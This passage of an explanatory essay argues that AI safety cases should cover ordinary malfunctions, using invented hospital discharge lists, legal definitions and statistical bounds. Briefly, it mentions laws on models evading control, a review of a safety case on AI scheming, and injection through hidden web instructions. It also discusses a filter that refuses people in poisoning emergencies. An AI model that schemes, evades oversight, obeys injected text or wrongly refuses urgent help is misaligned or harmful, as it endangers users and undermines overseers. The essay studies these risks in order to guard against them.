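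Other parts of the Act partly make up for this. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help it will give. Developers of general-purpose models must also document each model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build on it. This documentation must include the model's intended tasks, input formats and the origin of its training data, but it need not include error rates for particular tasks or advance notice of changes.

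The duties for high-risk systems are also not yet in force. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as some in critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. The later date would presumably apply to discharge software that counts as a medical device.

The EU has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, and these could cover some malfunctions. The Act's definition of *systemic risk* includes serious effects on public health and safety that can spread through the many products built on a model. The voluntary Code of Practice names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign it must also look for others, and the Code lists hallucination and unreliable performance as possible sources.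 A faulty update that affected thousands of hospitals might therefore qualify, though a developer could easily conclude that it didn't.

American state laws leave less room to include malfunctions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. If a bad update led to 60 deaths from wrong doses in 40 hospitals, the deaths would not meet this definition even if a court treated them as a single incident, because writing a wrong dose is not one of the three listed behaviors.

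New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern. The version that legislators passed in 2025 covered harm only if it involved at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and resulted from a weapon or from conduct by the AI that would be a crime if a person did it. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

Companies use such definitions in their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definition of "systemic" risk from the Californian and European laws, and OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company asked Congress for mandatory, "capability-based" safety regulation. Depending on its wording, such a law could create the same gap nationally.

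The legal objection is therefore about half right. Where sector law applies, it makes somebody responsible for a malfunction in a hospital or a car, but it gives that person only a weak claim to the developer's information. It often doesn't apply at all when someone asks a public chatbot about chest pain.

### Smaller harms, and limited attention

Some people who accept all this would still leave malfunctions out, because a wrong dose kills one patient while a pandemic could kill millions.

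Adding up the smaller harms narrows the difference. The 2,000 invented hospitals would issue about 29 million lists a year. If every hospital exactly met its target, about 2,900 severe errors would reach patients each year, and if 1 in 20 caused serious injury, about 146 people would be badly hurt. By comparison, the objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a probability below 1 in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For an event that kills exactly 1,000, that limit allows an average of less than 0.0001 deaths a year.

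But the sketch sets no upper limit on the size of the event. If it killed all 8 billion people, the same probability would mean an average of 800 deaths a year, before counting the loss of everyone who would have lived later. Averages therefore don't settle which risk deserves more effort, and anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is much higher than 1 in 10 million has good reason to give it priority. But giving extinction priority doesn't justify leaving the smaller harm out of the safety case.

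Reviewers' limited attention is a more serious problem. OpenAI set its bar for severe harm high so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Anthropic expects a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. Few people can review such a document well, and if it had several hundred more pages on dosing errors, misread road signs and invented court cases, they might miss the one weak claim about a biological weapon. The safeguards are also expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs.

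This is a strong reason to cover malfunctions and loss of control in separate documents with separate reviewers, but a much weaker reason to leave malfunctions out. The developer already tests its models for accuracy, tracks known bugs and decides when to release new versions, so it has most of the material. Writing this up for customers takes work, but the few specialists who study loss of control don't have to do it. Minor failures can also give early warning of major ones. If a model ignores an instruction not to change a booking, the team responsible for severe risks should probably hear about it too.

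### Who should argue what

A developer's safety case should therefore cover malfunctions, but only as far as the developer can know about them. It should state the limits within which it tested the model, the ways it knows the model fails, and how it will announce changes. The deployer should argue that the model is safe enough in its own setting. For the discharge lists, the work might be divided like this:

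| | Developer of the model | Hospital, with its software supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Tested limits | Error rates for lists of up to 30 drugs in English, with the number of cases tested | Shows that its own records fall within those limits, or tests the rest |
| Known failures | Drops items from longer lists; sometimes omits botulinum toxin because of a safety filter | Works out which patients this could hurt, and adds a check that counts the drugs |
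| Changes | Gives 90 days' notice, keeps the old version available and reports what it retested | Retests on its own records before switching |
| Incidents | Collects reports from all customers and warns the others | Reports errors to the developer as well as to regulators |

A safety case that covers malfunctions is more useful if the developer describes them specifically. If a developer reports that a model "omits items from lists of more than 30", a hospital can test for that in an afternoon and guard against it with a few lines of code. Most chatbots already carry a notice that they can make mistakes, which is true but too vague to act on. Developers have reasons to stay vague, since competitors and patients' lawyers could use a precise list of weaknesses, so a reviewer or a contract would probably have to require one.

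The developer's figures can't replace the hospital's own, because doctors write their notes differently from place to place. A large hospital can measure the effect of this, but a small clinic may not have the staff to do so. McDermid and colleagues suggest that regulators could help. For example, a national AI regulator could advise a shipping authority that doesn't know about language models. It could also watch for failures that cross several industries, such as every transport booking system failing at once. In return, the shipping authority would report problems that might matter elsewhere.

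The division also assumes that the developer and the deployer are separate organisations. When a developer offers its chatbot directly to the public, it is also the deployer. No hospital compares the tested limits with the actual use, and no pharmacist reads the answer. The developer chose the setting and can see how people use the product, so it must judge the context itself and is responsible for both columns of the table.

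## How should a safety case argue about malfunctions?

The invented hospital now has a list of hazards, some test results, a pharmacist who checks every draft and perhaps some information from the model's developer. To turn these into a safety case, it has to explain why they together show that the system is safe enough, and what would prove that conclusion wrong.

### The argument for the discharge lists

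The argument starts with one claim about patients and breaks it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Engineers often draw this as a diagram, but an indented list works too. All the numbers are invented.

- **Top claim: at most 1 severe error per 10,000 lists reaches a patient, not counting errors that were already in the record.**
  - **Context: the hospital has stated where and how it uses the system.** It covers adults on named wards, one version of the model, one prompt, and a pharmacist who checks every draft.
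    - *Evidence:* a written description, the staff rota, and notes from a week of watching real discharges
  - **Hazards: the hospital has searched for hazards by stated methods.**
    - *Evidence:* records of the HAZOP, fault tree, FMEA and STPA, and the hazard log
  - **Requirements: every hazard in the log has a requirement that someone can measure.** For wrong doses, the model may make a severe error in at most 1 of 1,000 drafts, and the pharmacist may miss at most 1 in 10 of those errors. For late changes of dose, the approval must lapse whenever the record changes.
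    - *Evidence:* a table that links each hazard to its requirement and its test
  - **Model: it meets its requirement.**
    - *Evidence:* specialists checked 6,000 drafts made from these wards' past records and found 1 severe error
  - **Pharmacist: she meets hers.**
    - *Evidence:* she missed 8 of 200 errors that the hospital had planted in drafts
  - **Limits: staff cannot use the system outside its context.**
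    - *Evidence:* tests in which the software refused children's records and records from other wards
  - **Monitoring: the hospital will notice when a claim stops being true.**
    - *Evidence:* a monthly count of missed planted errors, phone calls to a sample of patients, and the developer's agreement to announce changes

The requirements for the model and the pharmacist multiply to 1 error per 10,000 lists, which already equals the target, so the other hazards must contribute almost nothing unless the model or the pharmacist does better than required.

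The week of watching is included because what people do often differs from the written procedure. Habli and colleagues give an example from intensive care, where nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before they give a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may ask for the drug immediately and write the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would block this sensible adjustment. On the discharge wards, a nurse might let waiting patients read the unapproved draft, and some might take it home.

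### Multiplying the numbers

One severe error in 6,000 drafts is a rate of about 0.17 per 1,000, but with so few errors the true rate could be much higher. The 95% upper bound is 0.79 per 1,000. The pharmacist missed 4% of the planted errors, so it is tempting to calculate

0.79 per 1,000 × 4% = 0.32 per 10,000

and call the result a 95% bound. It isn't one, because 4% is only an estimate. Her true miss rate could easily be higher, and the multiplication makes no allowance for that.

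A simple remedy is to use a 97.5% bound for each number. Each bound is then wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so at least one of them is wrong at most 5% of the time:

0.93 per 1,000 × 7.7% = 0.72 per 10,000.

The hospital can claim this figure with 95% confidence. It is more than twice the first figure but still below the target, which leaves a small margin for other hazards.

### When the pharmacist misses more errors

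Suppose the hospital retests the pharmacist a year later with the same model. The table shows what happens to the top claim if she misses more of the 200 planted errors.

| Planted errors missed | 97.5% bound on her miss rate | Severe errors reaching patients per 10,000, best estimate | The same, 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 15% | 0.17 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 57% | 0.83 | 5.3 |

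With 20 misses, the safety case fails because the hospital can no longer show that patients are as safe as it wants. They may be that safe, since the best estimate is still far below the target, but that estimate deserves little trust because it depends on a single severe error in the model's test.

The hospital could have the pharmacist check fewer lists per hour or add a second check for the riskiest drugs. It could also test the model on another 6,000 drafts. If those also contained 1 severe error, the bound would fall to 0.9 per 10,000 and the top claim would hold again, although the pharmacist would still not meet her requirement. The hospital could legitimately rely on that result if it openly changed the requirement and explained why, but not if it collected more evidence only when the case failed and stopped as soon as it passed.

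Monitoring has to catch such a decline within months. If the hospital plants 30 errors a month, it could investigate whenever the pharmacist misses 8 or more in a quarter. At her original miss rate of 4%, this rule would raise a false alarm in about 3% of quarters. If her miss rate rose to 10%, the rule would have about a two in three chance of catching the change in the first quarter.

### Reasons to doubt the case

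A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, which the safety case must either answer or admit. A reviewer of the hospital's case might raise these:

| Claim | Defeater | Hospital's response |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | The analysts all trained together and may have missed the same things | Admits it, and adds hazards from incident reports |
| Model | The past records include few dialysis patients | Tests their lists separately |
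| Model | The specialists judged the drafts against records that may be wrong | Excludes such errors from the top claim |
| Pharmacist | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones | Plants mistakes that this model or earlier versions really made |
| Limits | A nurse could enter a child's details under an adult's name | Compares the patient's weight and age with the national register |
| Monitoring | Patients may not realise that an error harmed them | Phones a sample of them and goes through their drugs |

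The response about planted errors is only partly convincing, because the hospital has few real mistakes to copy. The hospital can at least calculate how much this matters. The bound of 0.72 per 10,000 stays within the target if the pharmacist misses real errors up to about 1.4 times as often as planted ones, so the case fails if the pharmacist misses them twice as often.

Excluding wrong records from the target is honest, but it doesn't protect patients from errors in those records. If 1 record in 2,000 contains a severe error, patients would go home with five times as many wrong lists as the target allows from these errors alone. A manager who reads only "at most 1 in 10,000" would be badly misled, so the hospital has to state the exclusion every time it quotes the target. It also needs a separate plan to improve its records.

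### What the published proposals do with malfunctions

The hospital can base the structure of its argument on the closest published model, the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument of Habli and colleagues. It links an ethical argument, which includes who benefits and who bears the risk, to an argument about the whole system and further arguments about the AI models inside it.

For the whole system, it uses SACE, which *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes as an iterative, eight-stage process. Engineers identify hazards in the system's real environment, derive safety requirements from them, and argue that the system is safe enough both inside and outside its operating context. The hospital's case is weaker on use outside that context, because it argues that staff can't use the system on children but doesn't address what would happen if they did.

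Habli and colleagues illustrate the requirements with a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires and alert the emergency services.

| Hazard | Requirements |
|---|---|
| The services miss a fire | Locate it to within 200 metres; inform them within 3 hours of its start; identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area |
| The services go to a fire that does not exist | Raise no more false alarms than the current alert service, which averages 52 a month |

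All of these requirements concern malfunctions, and engineers can measure each one. They also show why the argument about the system has to come before the argument about the model. If a fire starts just after the satellite has passed and the next pass is four hours away, the alert will be late no matter how good the neural network is.

A companion method, set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), covers the machine-learning model itself. It starts from the system's safety requirements and has six stages, which run from scope and requirements through data, training and testing to deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a result is bad. The process takes a lot of work. Markus Borg and colleagues, who used AMLAS for their experimental pedestrian braking system,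 note in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that it results in 34 pieces of safety evidence.

In one medical example, researchers found and reduced a problem because they had started from a named hazard. A single average score could easily have hidden the problem. Their model recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, and the hazard was a sudden change of dose, which can be dangerous. In a set of past cases, clinicians had made a large change 3% of the time, while the model recommended one 35% of the time. The researchers retrained the model with a penalty for large changes and information about the size of each change, and its rate fell to 8%. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and it does not show that patients would do better.

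A hospital that rents a language model can follow only part of AMLAS, because it did not choose the training data and usually can't retrain the model. The BIG argument has a separate part for general-purpose models, but Habli and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on dangerous capabilities, and its top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. This part therefore covers capabilities, and the part suited to malfunctions mostly assumes control over training. The BIG argument allows for a link between the two parts, but the hospital would have to work out what that link should contain.

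*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a library of templates instead. The team, mostly from the Australian science agency CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims, arguments and evidence in them. Their templates fit malfunctions as well as capabilities. For example, one limits a claim to stated conditions, and another is for arguing that a system is at least as safe as whatever it replaces. The team also found that many comparisons in the literature lack a clear threshold, and that at most 10% of the studies link their claims to monitoring of the system in use.

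Their worked example shows a danger of arguing by comparison. A government had two people score each tender from its suppliers, and in a pilot an AI model replaced one of them. Nobody knows the correct score for a tender, so the researchers measured how consistent the two reviewers were with each other. On 200 artificial tenders, the inconsistency was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person with the AI, against a limit of 5%. The researchers concluded that the AI could be adopted safely. But two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, and the difference between 3.0% and 2.8% amounts to less than one of the 200 tenders.

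A hospital is in a better position, because specialists can usually tell whether a dose is right. It also has good reason not to rely on a comparison alone. If doctors make a severe error in 1 of every 250 lists, a model that makes one in every 300 is "at least as safe", but without further checks, patients would go home with 33 times as many severe errors as the hospital's target allows.

The safety argument that Feakins and colleagues sketched leaves out malfunctions, but their general procedure would still be useful on a ward. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make it less likely or less severe, and then a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. British safety regulation expects that risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it further would cost far more than the improvement is worth.

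Under that principle, meeting a numerical target is not always enough. Patients with arthritis take the drug methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. If a few lines of code can catch that mistake, the hospital should add them even if it already meets its target.

### The engineering behind the argument

A well-structured argument is of little use without the engineering work behind it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined a published safety case about whether a Google model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. That subject lies outside malfunctions, but several of the documents the reviewers could not find would be just as necessary for the discharge lists:

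- **A definition of the system.** The reviewers could not tell whether the case covered the model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. In the hospital, the system has to include the prompt and the software that gathers the patient's record.
- **A classification of how critical it is.** This determines how strong the evidence has to be. Carmakers consider how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether someone can still prevent the harm. A wrong warfarin dose can kill, 40 patients go home every day, and a patient at home has little chance of noticing the error, so the hospital needs strong evidence.
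- **A statement of the residual risk.** This is the risk that remains after all the safeguards. For the hospital, it would include the bound of 0.72 per 10,000 and a separate estimate for wrong records.
- **Triggers for re-evaluation.** Google DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months, but did not tie this limit to measurable criteria.

The reviewers worked mostly from public documents, so the company may have some of this material internally. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it only as research.

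### When a safeguard for one claim weakens another

The safety case for a model used in medicine may need two top-level claims, one about dangerous capabilities and one about malfunctions. Different experts may review them, but if both claims depend on the same safeguard, a flaw in it weakens both.

A safety case for a public chatbot might cite a filter that blocks questions about poisons as evidence that the chatbot will not help a murderer. But the filter may also block the answer when a father asks how many of her grandmother's pills are dangerous because his daughter has just swallowed some. For him, the refusal is a malfunction, and his daughter could die because of it.

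Suppose that each day 100 people ask the chatbot how to poison someone and 10,000 people ask about a real poisoning emergency.

| | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be poisoners refused | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| People in an emergency refused | 10 of 10,000 | 200 of 10,000 |

The strict filter stops 15 more would-be poisoners than the loose one but turns away 190 more people who need help. A team working only on misuse would choose the strict filter, while one working only on medical errors would choose the loose one. The better choice depends on how much harm each answer and each refusal does, so whoever decides has to consider both numbers.

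Sometimes a better design removes most of the conflict. A refusal that gives the number of the local poison centre and tells the father to call at once delays him only a little and does not help a poisoner. Developers can also measure wrongful refusals like any other failure, and Lee, Zhu and colleagues include their rate among those that a safety case can bound statistically.

The reverse can also happen. If the hospital's model could look up doses on the web, it might invent fewer of them, but it would also be exposed to web pages with hidden instructions.

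The practical solution is a shared register of safeguards that lists every claim each safeguard affects. When the misuse team tightens a filter, it can see from the register that the medical tests need to be repeated. Habli and colleagues support a similar division of work, in which developers make sure that a model does not hide its behaviour or undermine oversight in any context, and assess the risk of harm as soon as the context is known.

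### Which changes reopen which claims

A change to the system rarely invalidates the whole safety case, so the hospital can save a lot of work by deciding in advance which claims each kind of change affects.

| Change | Claims to reopen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | Model, pharmacist | The new model may make different mistakes, which may be harder to spot |
| Someone edits the prompt | Model, and pharmacist if the layout changes | She may be used to finding each dose in the same place |
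| The drug database changes its units | Hazards, requirements, model | The old test records no longer resemble the new ones |
| The hospital adds a children's ward | All of them | Doses, hazards and staff are different |
| The pharmacist has to check more lists per hour | Context, pharmacist | She has less time for each draft |
| An error harms a patient in a way that isn't in the log | Hazards, requirements | The original search missed something |

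Until it has checked the reopened claims, the hospital can keep the old version running or have doctors write the lists.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose a standard argument that an updated system remains acceptably safe because the update followed a formal procedure, the new version is not significantly worse than the old one, and live measurements stay within limits set in advance. When errors are rare, the comparison with the old version can miss a real increase. Suppose the old model made 1 severe error in 6,000 drafts and the new one makes 5 in the same number. If the two were equally good, the new model would make at least 5 of the 6 errors about 11% of the time by chance, so the difference is not statistically significant and the update passes. But with 5 errors, the 97.5% upper bound on the new model's error rate is 1.9 per 1,000 drafts, nearly twice the limit in the model's requirement.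 The hospital should therefore test the new version against the requirement itself.

A full retest of 6,000 drafts would take specialists about 1,000 hours at 10 minutes per draft. They can save most of that time by running the new model on the same records and judging only the drafts in which a drug, dose, frequency or duration has changed. If 5% of the drafts change in this way, specialists have 300 to judge, which takes 50 hours. Some of the records should be new each time, because repeatedly adjusting the prompt to the same records may make the system do better on them than on new patients.

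### Criticisms of the method

Safety cases have long had critics. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four complaints: too little guidance on building a good argument, confirmation bias, dependence on the regulatory culture, and poor treatment of uncertainty. The newer templates help with guidance, and explicit bounds like those above help with uncertainty. Confirmation bias and dependence on the regulatory culture are harder to address.

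Nancy Leveson, the engineer who proposed the ideas behind STPA, has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She advises trying to show that it is unsafe. Defenders of safety cases reply that defeaters and outside reviewers serve that purpose.

Barrett and colleagues deliberately followed Leveson's advice in their review. Six people worked about one day a week for three months and found substantial problems with little help from the company. Many of their doubts arose when they first read the case, so even a much shorter review might have been useful. This supports the reply, but it is a single review, the reviewers judged its value themselves, and one of them had helped to develop the method they used. A hospital that only lists its own defeaters gets much weaker protection, because its staff will be tempted to choose doubts they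 can answer.

The review of the 2006 Nimrod crash highlighted another danger, that a safety case becomes paperwork nobody uses. Habli and colleagues reply that a safety case is above all a way of thinking about safety, and that this mindset is arguably its greatest strength. That may be true, but an organisation with the right mindset might do well without a safety case, and one without it can still produce an impressive document.

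A more practical protection is to connect claims to events on the ward. If too many missed errors automatically trigger a second check of every list, staff will notice when the claim about the pharmacist fails, even if nobody has opened the safety case for a year. Most of the studies that Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed lack this connection.

Some AI safety researchers would rather drop the argument and concentrate on the evidence. One of them, Greenblatt, is discussed by Feakins and colleagues and thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. The discharge lists suggest another answer. The test results for the model and the pharmacist both looked good, and only the attempt to connect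 them to a claim about patients revealed that a wrong record could defeat both. A good analyst might have found this without writing a safety case, for instance with the fault tree described earlier, but collecting test results would not have required anyone to look for it.

The most basic objection to safety cases is that nobody has shown that they prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who advocate them, acknowledge that industries adopt them because they seem sensible rather than because of conclusive evidence. Six decades of use are weak evidence, because industries often introduced safety cases after a disaster, when they were probably also changing many other things. Any later improvement could therefore have several causes.

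Researchers could test at least part of the claim. They might give several teams the same hospital system with known flaws, ask half to write a safety case and half to write an ordinary test report, and count the flaws each team finds. They could also compare recalls of infusion pumps before and after the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to submit safety cases, allowing for other changes in the industry. Until such evidence exists, a regulator has little reason to treat a product as safer just because it comes with a safety case, and should look at how well the evidence supports each claim in the case.
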